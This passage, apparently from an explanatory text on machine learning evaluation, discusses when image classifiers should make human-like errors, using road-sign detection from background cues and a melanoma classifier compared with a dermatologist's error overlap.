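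Whether inferring an object from its background is a strength depends on the job. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably be glad to have a hidden boat filed under "boat". A car that infers a stop sign from the look of a junction might stop correctly when a branch covers the sign, but it might also stop where there is no sign. In the sticker test, an answer counts as correct whether the classifier used the sign or the background. The road-sign team should therefore add pictures of similar junctions without signs, where a classifier that relies on the background will wrongly report one.

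Xu and colleagues argue that a classifier is more predictable if it fails where people fail, so its users can tell when to be careful. A driver expects trouble in thick fog and may be ready to take over from the car, but has no reason to expect trouble from a slight change in the kind of image noise.

The melanoma team may be better off with a classifier whose errors differ from a dermatologist's. Suppose a dermatologist judges 80% of moles correctly and a classifier 90%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 2 moles in 100. At a κ of 0.23 that rises to 5, and with the greatest possible overlap it is 10. A clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the two disagree would miss the fewest errors with the classifier whose errors overlap least with the dermatologist's, but it would also order more biopsies. Requiring human-like errors therefore makes sense only when the team can say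 who will rely on the similarity and for what.
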